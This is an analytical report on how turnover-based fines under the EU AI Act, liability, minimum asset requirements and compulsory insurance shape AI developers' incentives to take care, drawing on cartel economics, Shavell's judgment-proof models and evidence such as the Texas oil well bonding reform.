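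Bageri and colleagues estimated the size of the effect using an imaginary product that costs 30 to make and that nobody would buy at a price above 100. Without fines, the cartel charges 65. With a 40% chance of a fine of 30% of revenue, the formula gives a price of about 67. Consumers then lose 11.35% of their surplus, which is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If the authority ends the cartel 70% of the way through its life, the loss is 7.78%. With the same timing, the loss would be 1.83% if the chance of a fine were 10%, and 14.72% if it were 70%. A high enough expected fine prevents the cartel from forming, so the damage is greatest when enforcement is moderately strong. These results assume that managers consider a possible fine when they set prices, and Bageri and colleagues accept that many may not.

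With the figures from the AI example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 3% of revenue, the same model gives a loss of only 0.26%. The effect on AI prices would therefore be tiny, and it might not be harmful. Consumers are worse off when a cartel sells less, but fewer people can misuse a dangerous AI model if its developer sells less access to it. It would be more worrying if the developer responded by giving the model away and living on investors' money, which would reduce turnover while increasing use.

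### The case for turnover

Turnover gives some idea of how widely a firm's products are used. If a hiring program discriminates against one applicant in a hundred, doubling its customers will roughly double the number of victims and may double its sales. The link is much weaker for catastrophes. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs access to only one capable model, and its developer may have few customers. Free users also don't add to turnover. A fine based on a percentage of turnover therefore suits harms that grow with each sale much better than the rare, very large accidents that worry frontier regulators.

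The AI Act also counts sales of everything else the firm makes. According to a case summary on Lexploria, EU courts have accepted total turnover as one factor in cartel fines because it indicates a firm's size and economic strength, but they called it an "approximate and imperfect" indication. They treated sales of the goods concerned as an indication of the scale of the infringement. A law that counted only AI sales would remove the difference between the group with rockets and the stand-alone laboratory. It would also lead to disputes over how much of the revenue from a search engine or a phone comes from AI.

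Another argument is that rich firms would ignore a fine that was the same for everyone. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that fines should take the same share of each offender's fortune. Becker quotes him but disagrees, arguing that a fine meant to reduce harm rather than take revenge should depend on the harm. An expected penalty of €11 million outweighs a gain of €10 million for a rich firm just as it does for a poor one.

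Bentham's position is stronger if the gain from a breach grows with the firm, as it often will. Suppose a developer earns all its turnover from one model, and skipping tests lets it sell that model for an extra month. That month is worth more to a larger developer, and a fine set as a percentage of turnover rises accordingly, unlike a flat fine. But the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals only about eleven days of sales. If the developer keeps more than about 36% of each sale after running costs, the extra month is worth more than the maximum fine, even when the regulator is certain to impose it.

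The strongest argument for turnover may be that regulators can find it in a firm's accounts. *Penalising on the basis of the severity of the offence* (Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph, 2017) rates fines based on revenue as easy to apply and predictable for firms, but poor at reducing the harm from cartels. It rates fines based on damage as good at reducing harm, but difficult to apply and unpredictable. China's experience supports the point about ease of use. Its competition law requires authorities to confiscate unlawful gains as well as fine a share of sales, but they did so in only 28 of 291 investigations, according to figures in *Antitrust Sanctioning in China* (Deng and Katsoulacos, 2017). Unlawful gains are difficult to estimate, and a firm can challenge every figure in the calculation.

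In 2013 Bageri and colleagues thought that economists could estimate unlawful profits with reasonable precision. Katsoulacos, who worked on all three papers, was evidently less confident by 2017. AI regulators would have an even harder task. Economists can compare a cartel's price with prices in a competitive market, but regulators would have no similar benchmark for how likely a model was to cause a disaster that never happened. A developer's lawyers would therefore dispute the 1% in the example above.

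Katsoulacos and colleagues propose a compromise for cartels in which the fine is still a share of revenue, but the share increases with how much the cartel raised prices. The AI Act already does something like this by setting higher percentages for prohibited practices than for misleading answers to regulators. Regulators could go further within each category by charging a small fraction of the maximum for a late document and the full maximum for releasing a model after the developer's own tests had revealed a serious danger. This would make the fine depend more on the danger, though it could not raise the maximum for a small developer.

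### Can regulators correct the mismatch?

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that these percentages are only maximum fines. *Chapter XII* lets national authorities consider the gravity of the breach, the firm's size and any money the firm gained or saved from the breach. They can fine a diversified group far less than its maximum for a minor breach. Article 101 doesn't mention the developer's gain, but the European Commission must weigh the gravity of the breach and could count a large gain as part of it.

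This reply works only when the maximum fine is too high. In the first example, the Commission could fine the group €500 million, and the difference between the two firms' turnovers would then cause no problem. But it could not fine the smaller developer €500 million, or even the €50 million needed to cancel out its savings, because both amounts exceed that firm's maximum.

However, the Commission's July 2026 procedural rules also allow it to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when a breach threatens serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. Such an order can stop a small developer whatever its turnover. But the Commission has to find out about the danger in time, whereas a large enough expected fine gives the developer a reason to look for it first.

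### Do maximum fines protect competition?

Supporters of caps on fines also argue that bankrupting an offender leaves fewer competitors, so a fine meant to help consumers may hurt them. Bageri and colleagues summarise three objections from Spagnolo and Buccirossi. First, a large fine on one cartel discourages cartels in many other industries, so regulators should count the extra competition there as well as the competitor they may lose. Second, a bankrupt business can continue under a new owner, who may have fewer ties to the other members of the cartel. Third, if firms know that regulators will spare those close to bankruptcy, they have a reason to take on more debt.

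In AI, the first objection has to rest on safety, because a heavy fine on one developer might make twenty others test their models more carefully but would not create new competitors elsewhere. Regulators would have to weigh the accidents prevented against a more concentrated industry. The second objection depends on who buys the bankrupt firm. If a leading developer buys its models and hires its researchers, the business survives but competition still declines. A sale to a newcomer would preserve competition, but the newcomer would also get the dangerous model.

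Regulators can instead keep the maximum high and reduce the fine for a firm that proves it cannot pay. Levenstein and Suslow (2010) warn that such reductions can damage an authority's credibility and call for specific, objective and transparent criteria. The AI Act gives national authorities no test for the economic viability of smaller firms. A laboratory with low sales and rich investors could successfully claim that it cannot pay unless the authority also considered its cash and its owners' willingness to provide more.

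A better argument for moderate fines is that large ones can discourage useful activity. Bageri and colleagues cite a model by Katsoulacos and Ulph in which this happens because firms don't know whether their conduct is harmful and authorities sometimes punish harmless conduct. In some cases, the best fine in the model is zero. Bageri and colleagues doubt that this matters for price-fixing, since firms that secretly agree on prices know what they are doing. AI developers are much more likely to be uncertain, because many of their legal duties are new and competent engineers can disagree about whether a model's safeguards were reasonable. The argument is weakest for a developer that hides test results or lies to a regulator, because it knows that it is breaking the rules. Yet the AI Act sets its lowest percentage, 1%, for giving national authorities false information.

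## How does a firm behave when it could not pay for the harm?

A firm that cannot pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Shavell worked out the consequences in 1986 with a model in which a firm chooses how much to spend on care. Let *x* be that spending, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *h* the harm, and *A* the firm's assets. If courts make the firm pay for any harm it causes, careless or not, the firm chooses *x* to minimise

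*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *A*).

The best choice for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The two expressions are the same if the firm's assets cover the harm. If its assets are smaller than the harm, the firm ignores the part it could not pay for, so it spends too little on care. The poorer the firm is, the less it spends.

Suppose an accident would do €1 billion of harm, and spending €10 million on care reduces its probability from 5% to 2%. Care then prevents €30 million of expected harm. A firm able to pay the full €1 billion would save that amount in expected damages, so it takes care. A firm with assets of €50 million would save only 3% of those assets, or €1.5 million, so it doesn't. Care saves a firm more than it costs only if the firm has assets above about €333 million.

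A legal maximum on fines has the same effect as a shortage of assets. Suppose the only penalty for the accident is a fine, which the regulator sets as close to the harm as the law allows. The firm then stands to lose an amount equal to the harm, the maximum fine or its assets, whichever is smallest. A developer with assets of 5,000 and a turnover of 1,000 could pay for the harm five times over, but its maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is 30, so taking care saves it only 0.9. A maximum of 3% of turnover would give it enough reason to take care only if its turnover exceeded about 11,100.

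The two problems need different solutions. Raising the maximum fine to 1,000 would make the rich developer careful, but it would not change how the firm with assets of 50 behaves, because that firm already stands to lose everything it has. Damages have no such maximum, so a rich developer also has a strong reason to take care if victims can successfully sue it.

### Which firms take on a risky project?

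Now suppose the risk comes from a project that would earn 20. Even with care, the project would cost society 30 (10 for the care and 20 in expected harm), so nobody should start it.

| Firm (amounts in € millions) | Stands to lose | Expected saving from care | Takes care? | Expected result of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of 5,000, pays for all harm | 1,000 | 30 | Yes | Loses 10, so stays out |
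| Assets of 50, pays what it can | 50 | 1.5 | No | Gains 17.5, so enters |
| Assets of 5,000, pays only a fine of up to 30 | 30 | 0.9 | No | Gains 18.5, so enters |

The first two rows show how risky work can move to firms that cannot pay for the harm. The poor firm expects to gain 17.5 while society loses 30, because careless operation creates 50 of expected harm. The poor firm could even pay the rich firm for the technology, and both would profit as long as victims could not also sue the rich firm.

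The third row shows the danger of low maximum fines. If no firm can lose more than 30 and victims can't sue, rich and poor firms both enter without care, so the fines don't cause work to move from one to the other. Turnover-based fines shift work to smaller firms when they are high enough to deter the largest firms but too low to deter the others. Under Article 101, a group with a turnover of 100,000 faces a maximum fine of 3,000, three times the harm, so it would stay out, while the developer with a turnover of 1,000 would go ahead.

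A firm may have more to lose than its current assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that a firm takes more care if an accident would also cost it the money it earns from the activity. The same applies to a start-up with 50 in the bank whose shares are worth 600. If an accident would make the shares worthless, taking care costs 10 and saves the owners 18, so they should want the firm to do so even though it could pay only a small part of the damages. This could matter a lot for AI laboratories with high valuations. But the reasoning fails if the owners can move the staff and the models into a new company after a bankruptcy.

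### How firms change what they have to lose

In Shavell's model, care is effort that leaves the firm's assets untouched, like paying attention while driving, but testing an AI model costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, a firm that might go bankrupt can spend too much on it as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. If an accident bankrupts the firm, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. With an accident probability of *p*, each euro spent on care therefore has an expected cost to the firm of only 1 − *p* euros, and the people it would have owed money to bear the rest.

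For example, a firm with assets of 90 has a 60% chance of causing 100 of harm, and could reduce the chance to 51% by spending 10 on care. That would prevent only 9 of expected harm, so the care costs more than it is worth overall. But the firm still spends the money, because it expects to lose 54 without the care and 50.8 with it (10 for the care, plus 51% of the remaining 80).

Beard's effect is tiny for rare disasters. When the chance of an accident is 2%, a euro of care still costs the firm 98 cents, and the two-cent saving is far too little to make the firm with assets of 50 careful. The effect also doesn't occur when a turnover-based maximum, rather than a shortage of assets, limits what the firm can lose, because spending money on tests doesn't reduce turnover.

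More seriously, firms can deliberately put their assets out of reach. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, begin with New York taxis in the 1990s. A taxi licence, called a medallion, was worth about $275,000, but accident victims could rarely get anything from it because the owners had already borrowed against it. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, points out that staying small has a similar effect.

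In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn another $200 from it. An accident would do $1,000 of damage, and effort costing $18 reduces its probability from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it is certain to be repaid and therefore charges no interest. The entrepreneur then has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 on average, which is more than it costs. If the entrepreneur instead borrows $500 against the whole business and spends the extra $200, victims can claim nothing and the entrepreneur has no reason to be careful.

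An AI developer could do much the same by borrowing against its chips and paying the money out to shareholders. Che and Spier argue that punitive damages, which courts set above the actual harm, make such arrangements more attractive because the firm has more to protect. Higher maximum fines presumably have the same effect, so a regulator that raises the maximum may have fewer assets to collect from.

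Legislators could make lenders pay whatever the firm can't. Pitchford (1995) found in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* that this can lead to more accidents. Lenders who expect to pay damages charge more for their loans, which leaves the owner with less to lose. In the taxi example, a lender liable for the victims' full losses would want $389 back instead of $300. The entrepreneur would then have only $111 to lose, and the $18 of effort would save only about $11. Pitchford concluded that the best policy was either to make lenders liable for part of the harm or to require owners to have a minimum amount of their own money (equity) at stake.

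Later work suggested the danger was smaller. According to Che and Spier, some of Pitchford's main results no longer held when Lewis and Sappington (2001) gave lenders more ways to control the firm. In a reply, Pitchford (2001) wrote that wealthy lenders with bargaining power soften the perverse effect. Much depends on whether the lender can see what the firm is doing. If it can, it will offer terms that punish carelessness, and full lender liability then leads to the right amount of care. A technology company that funds a laboratory and has engineers working there is much closer to this position than a bank that lends against the laboratory's chips.

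Che and Spier prefer to limit which loans rank ahead of victims. Under their rule, the lender would have first claim on the $300 that the entrepreneur needs for the medallion, but victims would come before any further lending. Borrowing more would no longer protect the entrepreneur from victims' claims, and the necessary loan would stay cheap. A court would have to decide how much the business really needed, but Che and Spier show that the rule still beats the alternatives even if the court makes quite large errors. Those errors could be very large for an AI developer whose spending on computing power keeps growing.

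### Fines that come before any accident

In the examples so far, a firm pays only after an accident. Most fines under the AI Act instead punish a firm for breaching a duty, even if nobody is hurt. Such fines can influence firms that damages cannot.

Suppose the law requires the care that costs 10, and inspectors catch three in ten of the firms that skip it. A fine of 40 gives an expected penalty of 12, so the firm with assets of 50 takes care. Any fine above about 33 would do, because, as with the skipped tests discussed earlier, the expected fine only has to exceed what the firm saves. A court would have to be able to take 400 from the firm in damages to give it an equally strong reason to take care, because care reduces the chance of an accident by only three percentage points.

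A firm with assets of 20 would not take care unless inspectors caught at least half of offenders, whatever the maximum fine. A low maximum also weakens the incentive, because a firm has no financial reason to spend more on compliance than the maximum fine, even if it is certain to be caught. A high maximum does little more to deter a firm that could not pay it. If a small developer of general-purpose models has assets of €1 million and faces a maximum fine of €15 million, the €14 million it could not pay adds nothing to its incentive to take care.

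*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four grounds: what regulators and firms each know about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and the administrative costs. The case for regulation is stronger when firms could not pay or victims would not sue. AI may produce many victims who don't sue, because people harmed in a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used. Even a rich developer would then escape damages, but an inspector could still find that it had skipped a required test.

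Regulators' lack of knowledge is a reason to rely on damages. If regulators require the wrong tests, a firm worried only about fines will carry out those tests and no others. The prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to look for whatever would prevent the accident. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best for society. But damages add little incentive for a frontier-adjacent developer with few assets, so the choice of rules matters more for it than for a large group.

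Courts can produce some of the same effect by making firms pay only if they were negligent, that is, if they took less care than the law expects. Taking care then removes a firm's entire 5% chance of having to pay. In the main example, firms would take care if their assets were above 200, whereas the threshold is 333 when they must pay for every accident. This works only if a court can tell after an accident what reasonable care would have been.

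Neither fines for breaking rules nor liability for negligence prevents firms from taking on projects that nobody should. The firm with assets of 50 can spend 10 on the required care, expect to pay 1 in damages, and still make 9 from the project that earns 20, while society loses 10. Shavell points out that a firm that obeys safety rules doesn't have to pay for the harm its activity is still expected to cause. To keep the firm from taking on the project, the state would have to ban it, tax the remaining risk, or make sure the firm could pay for the harm.

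### Requiring a minimum amount of assets

A minimum asset requirement bars firms with less than a set amount of assets from an activity. In the main example, a requirement of 334 would exclude every firm that would be careless. Some firms would still take on the project earning 20, because a firm with assets of 334 would pay 10 for care and expect to pay about 7 in damages. A requirement just above 500 would keep every firm out of that project.

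But the requirement also excludes firms whose projects are worthwhile. Suppose another firm with assets of 50 has a project that would earn 60. It would take no care and create 50 of expected harm, so society would still gain 10. An asset requirement of 500 would prevent the project. In Shavell's 1986 illustration, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some firms willing to pay $100,000 to operate.

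Shavell found in 2005 that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. A firm whose assets fall just short of the harm behaves almost as well as one that could pay in full, so excluding such firms would prevent hardly any harm and would block some worthwhile projects. A requirement makes sense only if the average project would earn less than the expected harm from running it without care, which is 50 here.

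These results assume that a firm's assets are fixed, so the asset requirement affects only which firms may enter, not how careful they are. If owners can put in more money to qualify, the requirement can also make a firm more careful, and it excludes fewer good projects. Shavell says the best requirement is higher in that case. A laboratory with eager investors could meet it easily, while a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model might have to close.

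Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reach a harsher conclusion about care that makes accidents smaller rather than rarer. A firm may take no such care, even if it could pay for the reduced harm. Suppose an AI developer could build a system that cuts off users quickly after an attack begins. The chance of an accident is 2% either way, but spending 6 on the system reduces the harm from 1,000 to 400. A firm with assets of 500 could pay the full 400. But its expected cost would be 14 with care (6 plus 2% of 400) and only 10 without it (2% of 500, the most it can lose), so it takes no care.

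In this example, only firms with assets of at least 700 take care. Firms with slightly less take none, whereas in Shavell's model they would take slightly less care. The best asset requirement may therefore be 700, which excludes every careless firm and is well above the 400 of harm that a careful firm would cause. This level is right if the firms just below it would earn less on average from their projects than the 20 of expected harm they would create. If their projects were much more valuable, a lower requirement, or none, would be better under Kim and Koh's model.

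A regulator would therefore need to know what kind of precautions developers can take. Better customer screening makes misuse less likely, and a quick shutdown limits the damage. Most developers can do both, so neither model fits them exactly.

### Requiring insurance

Poor firms have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the firm with assets of 50 insured itself for the full 1,000, 95% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, usually by requiring a firm's assets and insurance cover together to reach a set amount.

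Suppose that amount is 1,000 and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. If insurers can see how careful the firm is, its premium is about 19 with care and 50 without. The cost of care and the firm's own possible losses bring its total expected cost to 30 with care and 50 without, the same as for a firm able to pay for all the harm. The firm therefore takes care, stays out of the project earning 20 and goes ahead with the one earning 60. The asset requirement of 500 would have excluded it from both.

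Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. Requiring full cover isn't always best, because a firm with a worthwhile project may be unable to afford the premium, which is about 20 in the example. Shavell adds that this problem matters less for businesses than for individuals, since a business may be able to borrow against its future earnings.

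The results are worse if insurers can't see how careful a firm is. A firm with assets of 340 takes care when it has no insurance, since care saves it 10.2. To reach the required 1,000, it would have to buy cover costing at least 13.5. It would then have at most 326.5 to lose, so care would save it no more than 9.8, which is less than care costs, and it would stop taking care. Insurers would foresee this and charge about 35, leaving the firm even less to lose. This form of moral hazard resembles Pitchford's lender problem, with the premium taking the place of interest. If the law required cover for the full harm regardless of assets, the firm would lose nothing in an accident and would have no financial reason to take care.

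Even then, insurance can keep out bad projects. The firm with assets of 50 would have to spend all 50 on the premium, so it would not start a project that earned 20. It would start the project that earned 60 but take no care, and society would gain 10. An asset requirement may be better where care matters a lot and insurers can't observe it, while insurance may be better where the main problem is firms starting projects they shouldn't. Trout likewise sees a trade-off in insuring AI developers, which corrects for their inability to pay but weakens their reasons to take care.

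Kim and Koh find that allowing insurance improves on a pure asset requirement, and that regulators should set the required amount at least as high as they would without insurance, and often higher. If it is high enough, even poor firms take full care in their model. But this result relies on an unusual kind of policy, which pays a fixed sum after an accident and lets the firm keep whatever the victims don't claim. In the example with a quick shutdown, a firm with assets of 100 would need cover of about 612 to reach the required 700. If it took care and an accident still happened, victims would claim 400 and the firm would keep 212. Ordinary liability insurance pays only what victims are owed. The firm would then have only the 88 or so left after the premium to lose, so care would save it less than 2 on average and cost 6. The firm wouldn't build the shutdown system unless the insurer checked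 for it before selling the policy.

Requiring assets or insurance makes less sense when the potential victims are a firm's own customers. Shavell argues that customers who understand a risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives even a poor firm a reason to make it safer. A bank that buys a chatbot can ask for test results and refuse to buy without them. People harmed by a stolen or misused model never had that choice, so the case for both requirements is strongest where AI developers put strangers at risk.

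## What happened in other industries when firms could not pay, and when they had to insure?

In theory, dangerous work should move to firms that could not pay for an accident. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes an American case that seems to fit. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed over production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, and its emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the company $3.8 million, but Life Sciences was then worth $32 and never paid. The case doesn't prove that Allied was trying to avoid liability, since Allied was also illegally discharging Kepone into the same river as Life Sciences, and one case can't show how common the practice is.

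Some hazards make workers ill long after exposure. A company that expects claims for such illnesses can leave the dangerous stage of production to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Under American state law, victims can commonly pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years, according to Hansmann and Kraakman in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the American economy, using a regression on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing rapidly. They found that small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than overall industrial trends would suggest.

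This fits the theory but has other possible explanations. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Courts could make parent companies pay for their subsidiaries, but an independent firm has no parent company.

*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) showed that small firms can multiply after liability rises even if every firm can pay in full. Suppose an accident at a plant with output *y* does 100 + 4*y*² of damage. An accident at a plant with an output of 10 would do 500 of damage, while accidents at two plants with an output of 5 would do 200 each, or 400 in total. If accidents are equally likely at every plant, owners who have to pay for the damage have more reason to run smaller plants, and new firms enter to serve the customers that the shrinking firms give up. All the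 firms still pay for the damage they cause, and the industry does less harm for the same output. An increase in small firms is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless researchers also know whether those firms could pay.

Alberini and Austin compared states instead of industries. In 1987, 27 states held polluters liable for cleaning up lesser toxic sites even if they had not been careless. By 1995, 40 did. In earlier work, they had found more spills in the states with these stricter laws, but states with serious spills are also more likely to pass strict laws. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less serious.

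They also found signs that firms were passing riskier processes to smaller companies, and thought the practice was widespread. According to the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number "has not necessarily grown".

The oil industry is a counterexample, because contracting out decreased there after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill raised companies' liability, according to *Liability and organizational choice*. Shell did announce plans after the spill to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, which Hansmann and Kraakman cite as an attempt to avoid liability. The proposed explanation for the overall decrease is that nearly insolvent contractors take too little care, and the extra accidents can cost an oil company more than it saves by using the contractors. This can happen only if the oil company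 still has to pay for some of the contractors' accidents. An AI developer that licensed a dangerous model to a small firm would face the same calculation if victims could also sue the developer.

### When parent companies gained more protection

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) had a better test, because a court ruling changed the law for some American factories and not for others. Superfund, a 1980 law, requires the owners and operators of toxic sites to pay for cleaning them up, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the EPA's priority list. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In seven of the eleven circuits (the regions these courts cover), a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some of them if it merely had the power to control it.

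The Supreme Court rejected both tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. After the ruling, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud, or had operated the polluting site itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget were no longer enough to make it liable. Parents in the seven circuits therefore gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

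Akey and Appel used EPA data for 1994 to 2003 on almost 7,000 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants in the seven circuits with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the others. That would be roughly 2,000 to 4,000 extra pounds per chemical per year for a plant at the sample average of 43,000 pounds.

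The plants polluted more, but Akey and Appel found no measurable change in their output or employment. Changes to production that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, became 15% to 17% less common. These changes were already rare, appearing in only about 5% of the yearly records, so the decrease was less than one percentage point. The extra pollution came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most. Investors seem to have valued the protection, since shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

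This evidence has two limitations. First, plants report their own emissions, although an EPA audit found that the reported figures were within 3% of the auditors' estimates in most industries. Second, the EPA may have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency, because it could expect to recover less from them. Some of the extra pollution could then be a response to weaker enforcement, though the plants still took less care after their parent companies had less to lose.

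This is good evidence of moral hazard, meaning a firm takes less care because someone else bears part of the loss. It isn't evidence that hazardous work moved to small firms, because the same subsidiaries kept making the same products. Some very large companies also fail to pay for their pollution. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

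### How small oil producers can undercut large ones

The most detailed evidence on who does dangerous work, and how carefully, comes from Texas. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when the state made oil and gas producers guarantee that they could pay for environmental damage. An earlier version of the paper includes a model of why an industry might have too many small firms even when large ones are more efficient.

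To illustrate the model, suppose a large producer can run an oil well for $90,000 a year and a small producer can run one for $100,000. Every well has a 5% chance each year of an accident that does $1 million of damage. Spending $10,000 on care reduces the chance to 1%. Each well adds $100,000 to its owner's assets.

A producer with 100 wells has assets of $10 million, enough to pay for ten accidents. Even if it took no care, it would have more than ten accidents in only about one year in ninety. It expects to pay for nearly all the damage it does, so it takes care. Its total cost per well is $110,000, made up of $90,000 for production, $10,000 for care and $10,000 in expected damages.

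A producer with one well can lose only $100,000. Taking care would cost it $10,000 but save it only $4,000 a year in expected damages, so it doesn't take care. Its cost is $105,000. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would take care and its cost would be $120,000. The small firm can undercut the large producer and win customers because others bear most of the cost of the damage.

Now suppose the state requires a surety bond of $500,000 for each well, which is a guarantee from a third party, usually an insurer, to pay up to that sum if the producer fails to meet its duties. If the insurer sees that the small producer takes no care, it will expect to pay out $25,000 a year and charge at least that, raising the producer's total cost to $130,000. If the producer takes care and the insurer can see this, the premium falls to $5,000 and the total cost is $116,000. The small producer now saves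 money by taking care, but the large producer still has lower costs, because an insurer would hardly ever have to pay for its accidents and would charge it very little.

The model therefore predicts that a bond requirement will drive out some small producers, particularly careless ones, and make the remaining small producers cut output and take more care. It also predicts that large producers will hardly react.

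### Texas introduces compulsory bonds

Texas already had rules against pollution and fines for breaking them. Oil and gas producers must plug wells with cement when they stop using them, since oil and salty water can otherwise leak into groundwater. When a company closes without doing so, it leaves orphan wells, which the state has to plug with public money. The Railroad Commission, which regulates these producers, imposed $5.2 million in penalties in 2001 and 2002 but collected only $1.7 million, according to figures that Boomhower quotes. Penalties usually went unpaid because the company had closed and had no assets.

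Boomhower looked at the smallest producers by output, which together produced 20% of the state's oil and gas between 1990 and 2001. They were responsible for almost all the orphan wells, 95% of the rule violations and 40% of the blowouts, which occur when drillers lose control of the pressure in a well.

The state first required bonds in 1991, but producers with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and they did so at 76% of licence renewals between 1992 and 2001. In June 2001 legislators abolished this exemption. A producer now needed a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or $6,600 for a well of average depth. It could instead cover all its wells with one "blanket" bond, at $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

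Insurers usually charged between 1% and 2.5% of the bond per year. For producers with weak finances or poor safety records, the rate could exceed 10% or 15%, and insurers might also demand collateral. For example, a producer with four average wells and sales of $30,000 a year would choose the $25,000 bond. At a 2% rate, it would pay $500 a year, or about 1.7% of its sales. At 15%, it would pay $3,750, or 12.5% of its sales.

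The way Texas introduced the requirement made its effects easier to measure. From March 2002, each producer had to get a bond when it renewed its annual licence. A company's renewal month depended on when it had first registered, and it couldn't avoid the bond by filing early. Similar companies therefore came under the requirement up to eleven months apart, for reasons unrelated to their finances or safety. Boomhower could compare companies that had just reached the deadline with those that had not, which is much more convincing than comparing Texas with another state or large firms with small ones.

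### Which producers left

The bond requirement caused about 6% of producers to leave the industry, in addition to those that would have left anyway. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports estimates between 4.5% and 7.5%, depending on the method. The highest estimate comes from a comparison with Louisiana, a neighbouring oil state, so a national slump is unlikely to explain the departures. Boomhower estimated that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel of crude would drive out only about 0.5% of producers.

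The table shows figures from the same appendix for the percentage of producers in each size group that left each year. Years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the requirement took effect.

| Year | Smallest fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2001 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 22.1 | 13.5 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
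| 2003 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

In 2002, 28% of the smallest producers left, compared with 7% of the largest. But the smallest had always left more often, so the bonds did not cause all of that 28%. The share leaving rose by about 12 percentage points from the previous year among the smallest fifth and hardly rose among the largest. That increase may understate the bonds' effect, because some producers probably left as soon as the law passed in June 2001. But fewer producers in every group left in 2003 than in 2000, so the bonds may have hastened some closures that would have happened anyway.

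Boomhower found that the companies that left had, on average, 42% more violations of water protection rules per well than those that stayed. For 22% of the companies that left, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' sales, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed. The other 78% had lower plugging costs relative to their sales, and some of them may have been responsible businesses that found the premium or the collateral too expensive. A Midland newspaper warned in 2002 that bonding could close thousands of "honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators".

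Boomhower thinks failures in the insurance market played a small part. Many insurers and banks offered bonds, they could look up each producer's compliance record, and the required sums were far below the cost of a serious accident. The requirement therefore probably did not exclude many safe producers, though this evidence doesn't show whether an insurer judged any particular company fairly.

Oil production in Texas did not fall much. Other companies took over about 88% of the leases (rights to produce on a piece of land) held by the producers that left in 2002. Some small producers that stayed in business also sold leases. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 9% in the surrounding years, according to Boomhower. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5% once they had a bond. Boomhower found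 that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost production stopped.

The bonds therefore made the industry more concentrated, as critics of compulsory insurance would expect. But small producers had held part of their market share only because they could leave others to pay for the damage they caused. If the same is true of some small AI developers, a rise in the leading developers' market share after a similar reform would not by itself show that the reform was a mistake.

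### Did the bonds reduce harm?

According to Boomhower, departing producers left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about 3 afterwards, a fall of roughly 80%. Part of this fall occurred because fewer producers were leaving by then. The number of orphan wells per lease among departing producers, a fairer measure, fell from about 0.08 to 0.025, or nearly 70%. The share of departing producers that left any orphan wells also fell in Texas relative to Louisiana.

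Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. The decrease came from small producers, while large ones showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This supports the theory, since better technology across the industry or stricter inspections would probably have affected large producers too.

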